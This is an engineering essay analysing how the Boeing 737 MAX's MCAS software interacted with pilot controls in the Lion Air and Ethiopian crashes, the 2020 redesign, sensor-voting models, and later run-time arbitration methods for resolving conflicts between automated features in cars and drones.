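The first activation moved the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees, and the crew's first correction reversed only 0.3 degrees of that. Their second correction was much longer, about nine seconds, but it only undid the second activation. They then followed the procedure and moved the cutout switches while the stabilizer was still 2.3 degrees below its starting position.

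This stopped MCAS but left the error in place. The thrust never dropped below 94 percent, as AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* points out, so the airplane kept accelerating and the air loads on the tail grew. The first officer tried the manual trim and said it wasn't working. Both pilots held the nose up for two and a half minutes by pulling back on their control columns.

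The two brief inputs at 5:43:11 moved the stabilizer 0.2 degrees in the nose-up direction, so the motor had power again. The crew had presumably switched it back on to use electric trim. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer 1.3 degrees in the nose-down direction, and the nose dropped until it pointed 40 degrees below the horizon. All 157 people on board died.

MCAS had continued to send commands while the motor was off, and it could act again as soon as the power returned. Unlike the conflict-tolerant features D'Souza and colleagues had proposed a decade earlier, it was not designed to account for being overruled. If the MAX had kept the 737 NG's cutout switches, the crew could have cut off MCAS alone and used their thumb switches for as long as they needed.

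The crew did have another way to regain control. Boeing's bulletin noted that pilots could use electric trim to neutralize the force on the column before moving the cutout switches, and reducing thrust would have made the wheel easier to turn. Ethiopia's final report of 2022 gives the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB contested that report, mainly because it thought the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew handled the emergency. Both views fit the recorded data. The crew could have recovered, but they had to take several steps in the right order while the airplane became harder to control.

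### The interactions on each flight

Atlee counts four interactions on the Lion Air flight. MCAS disabled the column cutoff. The electric trim switch reset MCAS, which let it act repeatedly. MCAS trimmed faster than the pilot could. Finally, MCAS could operate under the same conditions as speed trim while commanding the opposite. Speed trim moves the stabilizer nose-up to slow an airplane that is speeding up, so it would work against a dive that MCAS started.

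Her list for the Ethiopian flight repeats the column cutoff and the reset, then adds two others. The first is that MCAS could leave the stabilizer so far out of position that the crew could barely move it nose-up. The second is that speed trim and the autopilot routinely turn the trim wheels in normal flight, so a crew who see them turning have no particular reason for alarm. KNKT similarly says that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would probably have taken its movements for speed trim.

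*A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019) gives a broader list of six interacting features. It includes the trim wheels, which were slightly smaller than those on the previous model and therefore harder to turn, and the training simulators, which didn't reproduce MCAS. A simulator isn't a feature of the airplane in the sense used here, but the paper's point about pilots' habits belongs with Atlee's first interaction. The 737 NG let pilots stop a runaway stabilizer by pulling back on the control column, although the manual told them to use the switches, so many had probably learned a response that no longer worked.

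Most of these interactions involved only two features, and an engineer could have found them by checking each pair. In Atlee's diagram of the airplane's overrides and priorities, the only obvious interaction is the one Boeing intended, in which MCAS overrides the column cutoff. The reset was also deliberate, and it was harmless when the sensor was accurate. The crashes required a false sensor reading, the override of the column cutoff and the reset together.

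### Was it a software engineering failure?

As far as anyone has shown, the MCAS code met its requirements. The engineers Johnston and Harris concluded in 2019 that the case was too complex to reduce to a software engineering problem. Competition with Airbus, the position of the engines, the sensors, certification and training all played a part, and a programmer could not have corrected most of them.

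Bergstra and Burgess were "unconvinced by that conclusion". They reply that Johnston and Harris themselves describe a high risk of feature interaction, a classic software engineering problem that software engineers are responsible for looking out for. They also note that Boeing's remedy consisted mainly of new software. This second argument is weaker, as they partly acknowledge, because software can make up for a mistake made elsewhere, and MCAS itself was an attempt to do that for the engines. They do not accuse Boeing's engineers of negligence, because they write as outsiders without access to the company's records. Instead, they list four possible flaws in the software process, including a questionable safety classification and an intervention that went too far.

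Peter Ladkin, one of the commentators on the affair, had pointed out in his 1999 report that an investigator's verdict depends on how they divide up the system. This explains much of the disagreement. An investigator who treats MCAS as a component finds code that met its specification, while one who includes the sensor, the thumb switch and the pilot in the system finds an interaction that its designers mishandled.

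The emails that the House committee later published support Bergstra and Burgess on the main question. Boeing's engineers discussed what the feature should do when its sensor is wrong and the pilot keeps opposing it, and deciding that is part of specifying software. They foresaw the interaction but misjudged how serious it was. Johnston and Harris are right that other failures let the mistake reach passengers.

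### The rule and the other causes

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), it concluded that Boeing set events in motion, but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. These included the badly calibrated sensor, the previous crew's incomplete report, and the failure of a cockpit message meant to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant the message to be standard, but the software showed it only to the airlines, about a fifth of the total, that had bought an optional indicator. Boeing found the error in 2017 and scheduled the correction for 2020.

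Angle-of-attack sensor faults are fairly common, so they don't explain the crashes on their own. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. On the 737 NG, a false reading could set off alarms and distort the instrument readings, but it didn't make the airplane trim itself into a dive.

In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, because calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". On March 30, 2016, about three hours after program leaders approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical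 pilot did. Boeing says that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and that FAA staff observed the expanded version in flight tests. The international panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had understood the details, they would probably have discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

Three crews faced the same false signal and the same rule. The Lion Air crew on the evening flight to Jakarta had not been told about MCAS, and survived because they tried the cutout switches in time. The next morning's crew didn't try them and crashed. The Ethiopian crew had better information than either and did use the switches, but also crashed. Better training would have improved the odds without making the airplane safe. A different rule would have protected all three crews. A pilot with a bad sensor and no knowledge of MCAS could probably have kept flying if pulling the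 column had still stopped nose-down trim, or if MCAS had been able to act only once. Boeing put both limits into its redesign.

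## The 737 MAX redesign and the dispute over who should win, 2019 to 2026

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing rewrote the plane's trim software. The pilots' thumb switch overrode MCAS before the crashes and still does. Boeing changed how far and how often MCAS may move the stabilizer, and which sensor readings it uses. Three researchers at the University of Michigan think this was the wrong fix and want software to decide, during the flight, whether the pilot or MCAS should control the trim.

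### What the FAA approved

On the day it lifted the grounding, the FAA (2020) published a summary of its review that lists seven problems and their remedies. Four of the remedies changed the trim software:

| Change | Conflict it addresses |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | One faulty sensor could make MCAS trim against the pilots |
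| MCAS activates once per high-angle event | The pilots' thumb switch reset MCAS, which then trimmed again |
| A cap limits the total nose-down movement | Repeated commands could overpower the elevator |
| Each flight computer checks the trim commands of both | A computer fault could move the stabilizer against the pilots |

The 5.5-degree limit allows for the sensors' tolerances and for differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. If the readings differ by more than that for a set time, MCAS and speed trim shut down for the rest of the flight. A warning light comes on, but the crew don't have to respond. The Lion Air sensor, which read 21 degrees too high, would have failed this check.

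When the readings are closer together, the software takes the middle value of the left reading $L$, the right reading $R$ and its previous result.

$$m_{\text{new}} = \text{middle of } (L,\; R,\; m_{\text{old}})$$

If the previous result was 4 degrees and the right sensor reads a steady 4, the result stays at 4 even as the left sensor swings between 2 and 6. The formula also prevents MCAS from starting unless both readings are above the activation threshold, because when the previous result is below the threshold, the middle number can be above it only if both new readings are.

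The one exception is when a sensor's wiring fails. The computer detects the fault, discards that sensor and lets MCAS continue with the other. A second fault on the same flight could then trigger MCAS, but the FAA considers this extremely improbable, and MCAS would act only once.

The limit on repetition also guards against bad readings. MCAS now activates only when the angle of attack rises past the threshold while the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. A sensor stuck at a high reading since takeoff never shows this rise, so it should not start MCAS even if the comparison between the sensors fails.

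The thumb switch now pauses MCAS instead of resetting it. For example, if MCAS can move the stabilizer at most 2.5 degrees and has already moved it 1 degree when the pilot trims nose-up by 0.6 degrees over three seconds, it can add at most 1.5 degrees after the pilot releases the switch. Once the angle of attack falls, MCAS reverses whatever it added after the pilot's input, which returns the stabilizer to where the pilot left it.

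The cap is a backup that the FAA doesn't expect to take effect. The software compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS and speed trim if the difference reaches a limit. The pilots should still be able to hold the airplane level with the column alone. At the illustrative ratio of 2.5 degrees of elevator to one of stabilizer, countering one full activation takes 6.25 of the elevator's 15 degrees, and countering two would take 12.5.

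However, Boeing did not fully restore the column cutoff. Pulling the column still doesn't stop the trim motor while MCAS is active, because the cutoff would block MCAS in the tight turns Boeing designed it for. Boeing added a software version of the cutoff in case the mechanical switch fails, but it has the same exception. A pilot who pulls the column can now overcome MCAS with the elevator, although the motor keeps running until MCAS has finished its one command.

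The computer check resulted from the review itself. FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX Maneuvering* (2020), an independent expert panel's report, mentions a possible processor and memory failure, found in simulator tests, that could have moved the stabilizer and left the crew little time to respond. In most phases of flight, each of the two flight computers now calculates the trim command and compares it with the commands that both are sending. If the mismatches add up to one second, the computer that detects them takes over and blocks the other. At MCAS's speed, the stabilizer moves about 0.27 degrees in that time. The comparison can't reveal a faulty sensor because both computers use the same data for it.

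The FAA also required Boeing to ensure that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing revised the runaway stabilizer checklist. The steps that pilots must memorize now include controlling airspeed with the thrust levers, which the Ethiopian crew had not done, and the checklist has a note that the trim wheel is easier to turn at lower speed.

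### Testing MCAS as a whole

An international panel of regulators found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during the original certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. For the redesign, Boeing wrote a single safety analysis of the speed trim system, covering MCAS and the systems connected to its inputs and outputs. The FAA could then trace the effects of a fault from one system to the next without searching through separate documents, and an analyst looking for feature interactions needs to do much the same.

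Four airline crews each flew at least four of seven failure scenarios in an engineering simulator, without instructions on what to do. One scenario had an angle-of-attack error of 40 degrees, and another had an error too small for the 5.5-degree check to detect. In two others, a flight computer sent false trim commands. Four crews is a small sample for an airplane that thousands of pilots would fly, but the new design also required less of pilots than the old one.

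The independent panel found the changes compliant and safe. It listed eight further items that did not have to delay the airplane's return, and four of them were still open when it reported. They concerned the priority of an airspeed alert, a possible extra checklist step, and training.

### Two sensors, or three

If MCAS acts only when both sensors report danger, it activates falsely less often but misses more real events than if it acts when either one does. The size of the difference depends on how often sensors fail.

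Bergstra and Burgess use a simple model in which a sensor is faulty with probability $f$ and a faulty sensor gives a random reading. Let $a$ be the probability that this random reading is below the danger threshold. A single sensor then gives a false alarm with probability $p$ and misses a real event with probability $q$, where

$$p = f(1-a), \qquad q = fa.$$

If two sensors fail independently, each with false-alarm probability $p$ and miss probability $q$, the "either" rule gives a false alarm when at least one sensor does, with probability $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$. It misses an event only when both sensors miss it, with probability $q^2$. The "both" rule gives a false alarm with probability $p^2$ and misses an event with probability $2q - q^2$. With three sensors and majority voting, an error requires at least two sensors to be wrong in the same direction.

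Suppose a sensor is faulty on 2 flights in 1,000, and a faulty sensor is equally likely to read high or low. Then $p = q = 0.001$, which gives these results:

| Rule | False alarm | Per million normal flights | Missed event | Per million real events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | $p$ | 1,000 | $q$ | 1,000 |
| Either of two | $2p - p^2$ | 1,999 | $q^2$ | 1 |
| Both of two | $p^2$ | 1 | $2q - q^2$ | 1,999 |
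| Two of three | $3p^2 - 2p^3$ | 3 | $3q^2 - 2q^3$ | 3 |

(The formulas for missed events in the paper's appendix contain algebra slips, which the table corrects. The argument doesn't depend on them.)

Voting makes both errors rare, whereas two sensors can only trade one for the other. Bergstra and Burgess were more interested in another benefit of the third sensor, that it would keep MCAS available. If MCAS switches off whenever two sensors disagree, a single fault is enough to lose it. In their model this happens with probability

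$$1-(1-f)^2 = f(2-f),$$

or on 3,996 of a million flights at the assumed fault rate. With three sensors, MCAS is lost only if no two of them agree, which has probability $f^2(3-2f)$, or 12 in a million.

These figures assume the sensors fail independently. If ice or a repeated maintenance error makes every sensor read high on one flight in 100,000, this adds about 10 false alarms per million flights to every row. The "both" rule then gives 11 instead of 1, and a third sensor of the same kind doesn't help. Protecting against shared faults requires a source of information that works differently.

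Boeing chose the "both" rule, with MCAS shutting down when the sensors clearly disagree. Bergstra and Burgess concluded from the early announcements of this design that Boeing's engineers must have regarded MCAS's value as stall protection as minimal or nonexistent, because a bird can disable one sensor during takeoff and MCAS would then be off for the whole flight. The FAA's tests support them, since the airplane's stall behavior met regulations both with and without MCAS in a large set of test flights.

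Bergstra and Burgess also argued that after a bird strike, the crew would have to fly the MAX without MCAS, which no 737 pilot had trained for. They therefore expected that Boeing would have to provide simulator training or install more sensors, and they thought it implausible that the company could carry out its plan as announced. They were right about the training, since the FAA required pilots to complete a session in a full flight simulator, but the agency approved the design with two sensors. It also flew the airplane to confirm that a crew could land safely after a complete failure of speed trim and MCAS.

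### The 737-10 and the upgrade deadlines

The sensor question came up again with the largest MAX model, the 737-10, which the FAA certified on October 20, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that it was the first commercial airplane to go through the full requirements of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the US Congress passed in 2020 after the crashes. The act set stricter requirements for safety assessments and for evaluations of how crews use the airplane.

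The 737-10 has an "enhanced angle-of-attack system" to deal with erroneous readings. Boeing promises to make the system standard across the MAX family, according to its announcement in ATC News' *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* (2026). The certification also triggered two deadlines for the rest of the fleet. Any 737 newly certificated from October 2027 must have protection against erroneous angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Existing MAX airplanes must have both by October 2029. The deadlines apply to airplanes registered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

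The second requirement adds a way for the crew to silence a false stall warning. The 2020 redesign kept a false reading from moving the stabilizer but did not require this. On the Lion Air flight, a false stall warning vibrated the captain's control column while he tried to work out what was wrong. The last US-registered airplanes may get the upgrade eleven years after that crash.

### Three versions of MCAS in a simulator

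Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, object that the redesign still fixes in advance whether the pilot or MCAS has priority, which is a more basic problem than the number of sensors. In their view, the original MCAS could always override the pilot, the new one lets the pilot override MCAS, and either arrangement fails when the side with priority is wrong. They propose a third version, SA-MCAS (for "semi-autonomous"), in which an arbiter chooses between the pilot and MCAS according to the situation.

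They compared the three in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, adding modules for MCAS, sensor faults and a scripted pilot. They ran 225 simulated takeoffs and 100 landings under varying conditions to check that the pilot module flew normal maneuvers properly. They also recreated the Lion Air flight with a sensor offset of about 15 degrees. The simulated path closely followed the real one, although Indonesian investigators put the error at 21 degrees. When the simulated pilot did not respond to the first false activation, the airplane dived almost at once.

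The faults took three forms, where $x(t)$ is the true angle of attack at time $t$ and $\hat{x}(t)$ the sensor's reading:

- In a sudden error, the sensor sticks at one value, $\hat{x}(t) = \delta$. The researchers assign the Ethiopian crash to this type.
- In a delta error, the reading is off by a constant amount, $\hat{x}(t) = x(t) + \delta$, as on the Lion Air flight.
- In a gradual error, the reading drifts away from its value at the start of the fault, $\hat{x}(t) = x(t_0) + g(t)$, where $g$ is a linear, quadratic or logarithmic function.

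For sudden and delta errors, they varied $\delta$ from 0 to 90 degrees, the duration of the fault from 10 to 80 seconds, and the pilot's reaction time from 0 to 10 seconds, changing one at a time to look for the point beyond which the pilot could no longer save the airplane. The simulated pilot responded to a false activation with a tenth of the available elevator and turned the trim wheel by hand at 3.5 turns a second.

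The pilot could also be at fault. In one test, the pilot raised the nose to between 20 and 90 degrees, stalled, and began to recover 5 seconds later. In another, the pilot always raised the nose to 50 degrees, but the delay before recovery varied.

| Test | Original MCAS | Boeing's redesign | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor stuck or offset, pilot reacts after 5 seconds | Lost once the error triggers MCAS | Recovered | Recovered |
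| One sensor drifting | Recovered only below certain drift rates | Recovered | Recovered |
| Pilot stalls at 50 degrees nose-up: longest delay that still allows recovery | 5.63 seconds | About 3.9 seconds | About 5.6 seconds |

With the original MCAS, the simulated pilot could not recover after a third false activation. A pilot who reacted quickly could recover from a short fault, but if the fault lasted too long, no reaction was fast enough. For linear drift, $g(t) = ct$, recovery required $c$ to be below 1.5. The limit was also 1.5 for quadratic drift, and it was 222.5 for logarithmic drift.

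The redesigned MCAS passed every sensor test, as expected, because only one of the two sensors was wrong in those tests. Curran and colleagues point out that it could still act on a false reading if both sensors were wrong by a similar amount. Their main evidence against the redesign is the stall test, in which the pilot had about 1.7 seconds less to react than with the original MCAS. They attribute this to the redesign being limited to one activation, whereas the original kept pushing the nose down.

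### An arbiter that checks the sensors

SA-MCAS relies on synthetic air data, which are estimates of quantities such as the angle of attack that a computer calculates from other measurements. The Boeing 787 already uses a system of this kind. The arbiter works in four steps:

1. It estimates the angle of attack in two ways. One uses the geometry of the airplane's motion through the air, and the other works backward from lift, speed and altitude.
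2. It compares the two estimates and discards them if they differ by more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.
3. It compares the left sensor with the surviving estimate and accepts the reading if the two are within $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it tries the right sensor.
4. If it has accepted a reading and that reading indicates a stall or the risk of one, MCAS moves the stabilizer. If it has accepted none, MCAS does nothing.

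Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 degree, the left sensor reads 25 degrees, the right one reads 4, and the estimates are 3.8 and 4.3. The arbiter rejects the left reading and accepts the right one, so MCAS stays inactive. If both sensors read 25, the arbiter rejects both, while Boeing's comparison would show no disagreement. If the estimates are 4 and 9, the arbiter can't use them to check the sensors, so MCAS again stays inactive.

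Curran and colleagues set a tight tolerance because they would rather have MCAS miss an event than act on bad data. They could have let MCAS continue on the last good reading or on the estimate, but they chose to discard doubtful data so that the arbiter would not become a new single point of failure.

The arbiter checks only whether MCAS has good data and never examines the pilot's command, even though Curran and colleagues present it as choosing between pilot and machine. MCAS acts if the data pass the check and show a high angle of attack, and it does not intervene if the data fail. Priority therefore depends on whether the sensors are working, and SA-MCAS will oppose a pilot who has a good reason to pull up as readily as one who is making a mistake.

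### Four turns of the wheel a second

To show how hard repeated activations were to counter, Curran and colleagues calculate how fast a pilot would have to turn the trim wheel by hand. They assume 18 turns per degree of stabilizer, 2.5 degrees per activation and 11 seconds until the next one:

$$\frac{18 \times 2.5}{11} \approx 4.09 \text{ turns per second.}$$

They consider it impractical to keep this up for more than a few seconds. Their simulated pilot falls behind because, at 3.5 turns a second, he needs almost 13 seconds to undo one activation, plus 5 seconds to react. The airplane crashes only after he misses the deadline several times.

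The result is sensitive to the number of wheel turns per unit of trim, which is one degree. An article from the SCSC, a British club for engineers of safety-critical systems, gives 15. The required speed is then 3.41 turns a second, so a pilot who turned the wheel at 3.5 turns a second from the start would just keep up.

The 11-second deadline is more doubtful. According to the FAA, the original MCAS issued a new command five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switch, so holding the switch delayed the next activation. The checklist also told crews to use the cutout switches before trimming by hand, which cut power to the motor and stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer. The crews in the two crashes mostly opposed MCAS with the thumb switches, which moved the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees a second. That is equivalent to 3.6 turns of the wheel a second, also less than 4.09. The calculation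 therefore gives a fair idea of how MCAS outpaced the pilots, but it doesn't describe their physical actions.

### Should the pilot always win?

Pilots sometimes cause the stall themselves, as the first officers of Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 did by pulling the nose up. A rule that always favors the pilot would not have helped either crew, but it would have helped on China Airlines 140, where the first officer was pushing the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. No fixed ranking suits all three flights, so Curran and colleagues are right to look for a better rule.

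Their case against Boeing's redesign is weaker, partly because it misdescribes the original design. They write that MCAS had "absolute authority" and that there was not even a switch to cut off its control of the stabilizer. The FAA states that either pilot could override MCAS with the thumb switches and disable it with the cutout switches, as a Lion Air crew did the evening before the crash. The cutout switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim. But the pilot already outranked MCAS in 2018, so the crashes show what happens when the lower-ranked source can repeat its command without limit, rather than when a machine has fixed priority over a human.

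The stall test depends on the same point. In the simulation, the original MCAS activates again every 11 seconds while the angle of attack stays above 17 degrees. In the FAA's account, it activated again only if the pilot used the electric trim. A pilot who pulled the airplane into a stall without using the electric trim would apparently have received one activation from the original MCAS too. The 1.7-second advantage may therefore come from how the researchers rebuilt the software. They had to work from press coverage and regulators' documents, and they call the result a best-effort replica.

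Even if the advantage is real, it is in stall protection, which Boeing did not design MCAS to provide. The airplane meets the stall rules without it. Stall protection could still be a good idea for the 737, but a designer who wanted it would start from different requirements, including the "either" rule for sensors and probably more than 2.5 degrees of authority. Curran and colleagues acknowledge that SA-MCAS generally can't save the airplane when the pilot takes longer than about 6 seconds to respond, and that saving it then would require more authority than MCAS now has.

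The simulated pilots are another limitation. They follow a script, reacting after a fixed delay and then turning the wheel at a constant speed. They have no second pilot to consult, no alarms to distract them and no fatigue. A real pilot might do much better, for example by pulling harder than a tenth of the elevator's range, or much worse, as the first officer on the Lion Air flight did. The tests can rank the three designs under identical conditions, but 3.9 seconds is not a measured limit for airline crews.

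The arbiter can also make mistakes. Curran and colleagues write that its independent estimates ensure that similar errors in both sensors will never go unnoticed, but these estimates use data from the same left and right air data units as the sensor readings. On the 737 MAX, a false angle of attack also distorts the airspeed and altitude that these units report, and one of the two estimates uses speed and altitude. If the airspeed is 10 percent too low, the lift equation gives a lift coefficient about 23 percent too high, which makes the estimated angle of attack too large. The other estimate may expose the error, but blocked airspeed probes, as on Air France 447, could affect both estimates.

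The consequences of such a mistake depend on MCAS's authority. SA-MCAS brings back repeated activation, so if the arbiter accepts a false high reading, the airplane is in the same situation as the Lion Air flight. In Boeing's redesign, the same mistake adds at most 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim, and the pilots can hold the nose up with the column. Boeing could also check the sensors against synthetic air data while keeping the single activation and the cap. That would catch many shared sensor faults and limit the damage from the rest, but it would still give up whatever help repeated activations provide in a stall. If the enhanced system on the 737-10 gets its information independently of the two existing sensors, Boeing may already be close to this design.

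Curran and colleagues suggest hundreds of simulated flight hours with real pilots before SA-MCAS goes into an airplane. They would also teach pilots its limits and let them switch it off if it behaves incorrectly. They concede that this switch may seem to contradict their aim, but reply that their argument concerns conflicts while MCAS is running. Still, a pilot who can switch SA-MCAS off has final authority over it, provided that the pilot recognizes the fault in time.

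## Drones and rules computed at run time, 2018 to 2026

The arbiter that Curran and colleagues proposed for the 737 checks the sensors during the flight but doesn't predict how the pilot's or MCAS's command would affect the airplane. Eunsuk Kang of Carnegie Mellon University and several groups of co-authors have developed arbiters that make such predictions, first for cars and then for drones. An engineer gives the arbiter a requirement and a model of the surroundings, and the arbiter calculates which command would best meet the requirement. Kang calls this "context-driven resolution" in a 2021 conference talk, *Safe Composition through Dynamic Feature Interaction Resolution*.

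Fixed rankings had become harder to justify because cars can now download new features after they are sold, and engineers can't rank features that don't exist yet. The right ranking can also change with the traffic, as it did for the car that met a van and then a sports car.

### Requirements with a margin

To compare two commands, an arbiter needs to know more than whether each one meets the requirement. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on measured quantities over time that also gives the margin by which each is met. In STL, "always stay more than 5 m from an obstacle", applied to the next four seconds, is

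$$\Box_{[0,4]}\,(d > 5),$$

where the box means "always", the brackets give the period in seconds, and $d$ is the distance in meters.

Suppose the distances, measured once a second, are 9, 7, 5.5, 6 and 8 m. Subtracting the required 5 m from each gives 4, 2, 0.5, 1 and 3 m. The margin of an "always" requirement is the smallest of these, 0.5 m. If the third distance had been 4 m, the margin would have been −1 m, and a negative margin means the drone broke the requirement.

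The margin for "at some point" is the largest value in the period. For "and" it is the smaller of the two margins, for "or" it is the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "If the battery is low, land within a minute" means the same as "the battery is not low, or the drone lands within a minute", so its margin is the larger of the margins for those two conditions.

The margin of an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment. A drone that passes an obstacle once at 5.5 m has the same margin as one that hovers 5.5 m away for an hour, although a gust is much more likely to push the hovering drone into the obstacle.

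### A drone between a boundary and another drone

One conflict can show how the three run-time methods differ. Suppose a drone is hovering in a narrow passage, with no room to climb or dodge sideways. The boundary of its permitted area is 8 m to the east. Another drone is 8 m to the west, flying toward the first at 3 m/s.

One feature is required to keep the drone more than 5 m from other drones, and commands 4 m/s east. A second is required to keep it more than 5 m from the boundary, and commands 4 m/s west. After one second the distances would be:

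| Velocity | To the boundary | To the other drone | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s east | 4 m | 9 m | −1 m |
| 4 m/s west | 12 m | 1 m | −4 m |
| Hover, the average of the two | 8 m | 5 m | 0 m |
| 1.5 m/s east | 6.5 m | 6.5 m | 1.5 m |

A priority rule could only select one of the first two rows, each of which breaks a requirement. Averaging leaves the drone exactly 5 m from the other drone, when the distance should be more than 5 m. The last row meets both requirements, but neither feature generated it.

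### Choosing among the features' commands

Raghavan, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Property-Driven Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions*, replaced the ranking with one requirement for the whole car. In their simulations, the arbiter went through these steps every tenth of a second:

1. It collected the commands for one variable, such as the car's acceleration.
2. For each command, it ran a model of the car and the traffic forward, assuming that the feature would keep sending the same command.
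3. It computed the requirement's margin for each predicted path.
4. It passed on the command with the largest margin.

If $\varphi$ is the requirement, $s_a$ the path that the model predicts for command $a$, and $\rho$ the margin, the arbiter chooses

$$a^* = \underset{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_n\}}{\arg\max}\; \rho(\varphi, s_a).$$

The assumption in the second step is crude because features change their commands all the time. Avoiding it would require every supplier to provide a model that predicts its feature's behavior, which the researchers considered unrealistic after talking to automotive engineers. They point out that most features change a car's speed gradually and that the arbiter can soon correct a bad choice.

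In their worked example, a car doing 60 km/h is 12 m behind one doing 50. At those speeds it would hit the other car in 4.3 seconds. The requirement is that whenever this time to collision drops to 5 seconds or less, it must rise above 5 again within three seconds. Cruise control commands a slight acceleration of 0.1 m/s², and a speed limiter commands −0.45 m/s². The model predicts these times to collision:

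| Seconds from now | With cruise control's command | With the limiter's command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.19 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 3.91 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 4.59 |

The best value in each column determines the margin, which is 3.19 − 5 = −1.81 for cruise control and 4.59 − 5 = −0.41 for the limiter. Both commands break the requirement, so a pass/fail test could not have distinguished them. The arbiter chooses the limiter's command because it comes closer to meeting the requirement.

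For the case study, the team simulated three cars in one lane and controlled the middle one. It had cruise control, a speed limiter, automatic emergency braking and a feature that brakes gently to keep a gap. They ran four scenarios for each pair of features, once with the new arbiter and once with a baseline rule that always took the lowest acceleration. They describe two of the results in detail:

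- When cruise control conflicted with the speed limiter, the baseline kept the car slow, and the car behind hit it after about 45 seconds. The new arbiter switched back and forth between the two features until all three cars were traveling at similar speeds, and nobody crashed.
- When cruise control conflicted with gentle braking, the car in front was too slow and the one behind too fast for either command to help. With the baseline, the car behind hit the middle one after 17.5 seconds. With the new arbiter, this happened shortly after 20 seconds. All three cars eventually collided in both runs.

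The second result gives the driver more time to react, so Raghavan and colleagues count it as an improvement. But a later collision can also be more severe if the car has picked up speed by then.

The first scenario is more convincing because it shows the lowest-acceleration rule failing in a situation where slower isn't safer. The researchers also tried a stricter requirement, that the time to collision always stay above the minimum, and were surprised to get almost the same behavior. The looser requirement contains an "or", which takes the larger margin, so the arbiter kept acting to increase the time to collision even when it was already ample.

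The arbiter made the simulations take 15.1 percent longer with the stricter requirement and 17.8 percent longer with the looser one, which looks further ahead. These figures come from models running on ordinary computers, and the team says they don't predict how fast the arbiter would run in a real car.

In the drone conflict, this method first chooses 4 m/s east, because a margin of −1 is better than −4. If it looks one second ahead and chooses again every tenth of a second, it starts alternating between the two features after about 0.6 seconds, and the drone drifts east in small jerks. The drone comes within 5 m of the boundary after about one second, when the other drone is still 8 m away. A steady 1.5 m/s would have met both requirements for two seconds.

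### Building a command that no feature proposed

Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis-based resolution of feature interactions in cyber-physical systems*, proposed letting the arbiter consider other commands when none of the features' own commands is satisfactory. They tried this on an autonomous drone, as an alternative to priority lists and other fixed strategies. As Chu and colleagues describe it, the method takes two conflicting commands, enumerates possible alternatives and uses STL margins to find the one that best serves both features.

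Suppose the arbiter scores each candidate by the smaller of the two features' margins. It then chooses

$$a^* = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; \min\bigl(\rho(\varphi_1, s_a),\; \rho(\varphi_2, s_a)\bigr),$$

where $A$ contains every command that the arbiter is willing to consider. In the drone conflict, the answer is 1.5 m/s east, which keeps the drone midway between the boundary and the other drone. This differs from averaging the commands, because the calculation takes into account that the other drone is moving and the boundary is not.

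Considering more commands takes more computing time. If the arbiter tries every speed from 4 m/s west to 4 m/s east in steps of 0.5 m/s, it has to run the model for 17 candidates instead of two. In open air, where the drone can move in three dimensions, the same steps on each axis give $17^3 = 4{,}913$ candidates. An arbiter can use a more efficient search, but it still has to finish before the drone needs its next command.

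A new command may also be untested. The developers of the two features presumably checked what the drone does at 4 m/s in each direction, but they had no reason to check what it does when it moves toward a boundary at 1.5 m/s with another drone behind it.

The method also needs two commands of the same kind, such as two velocities. If one feature commands the drone to land and another commands it to fly on to a hospital, there may be no command in between.

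### Relaxing the requirements

In the narrow passage, even the best command soon stops working. After two seconds, the other drone is 10 m from the boundary, so no position between them is more than 5 m from both. After three seconds, the gap has narrowed to 7 m. Unless the other drone turns away, the drone has to break at least one of its requirements.

Chu and colleagues let the arbiter change the requirements. For each feature, the user writes the original requirement and the weakest version that would still be acceptable. When no command can satisfy both originals, the arbiter looks for a command and a pair of weaker requirements that fit together, while keeping the total amount of weakening as small as possible:

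$$\min_{\theta_1,\,\theta_2,\,a}\; \Delta_1(\theta_1) + \Delta_2(\theta_2).$$

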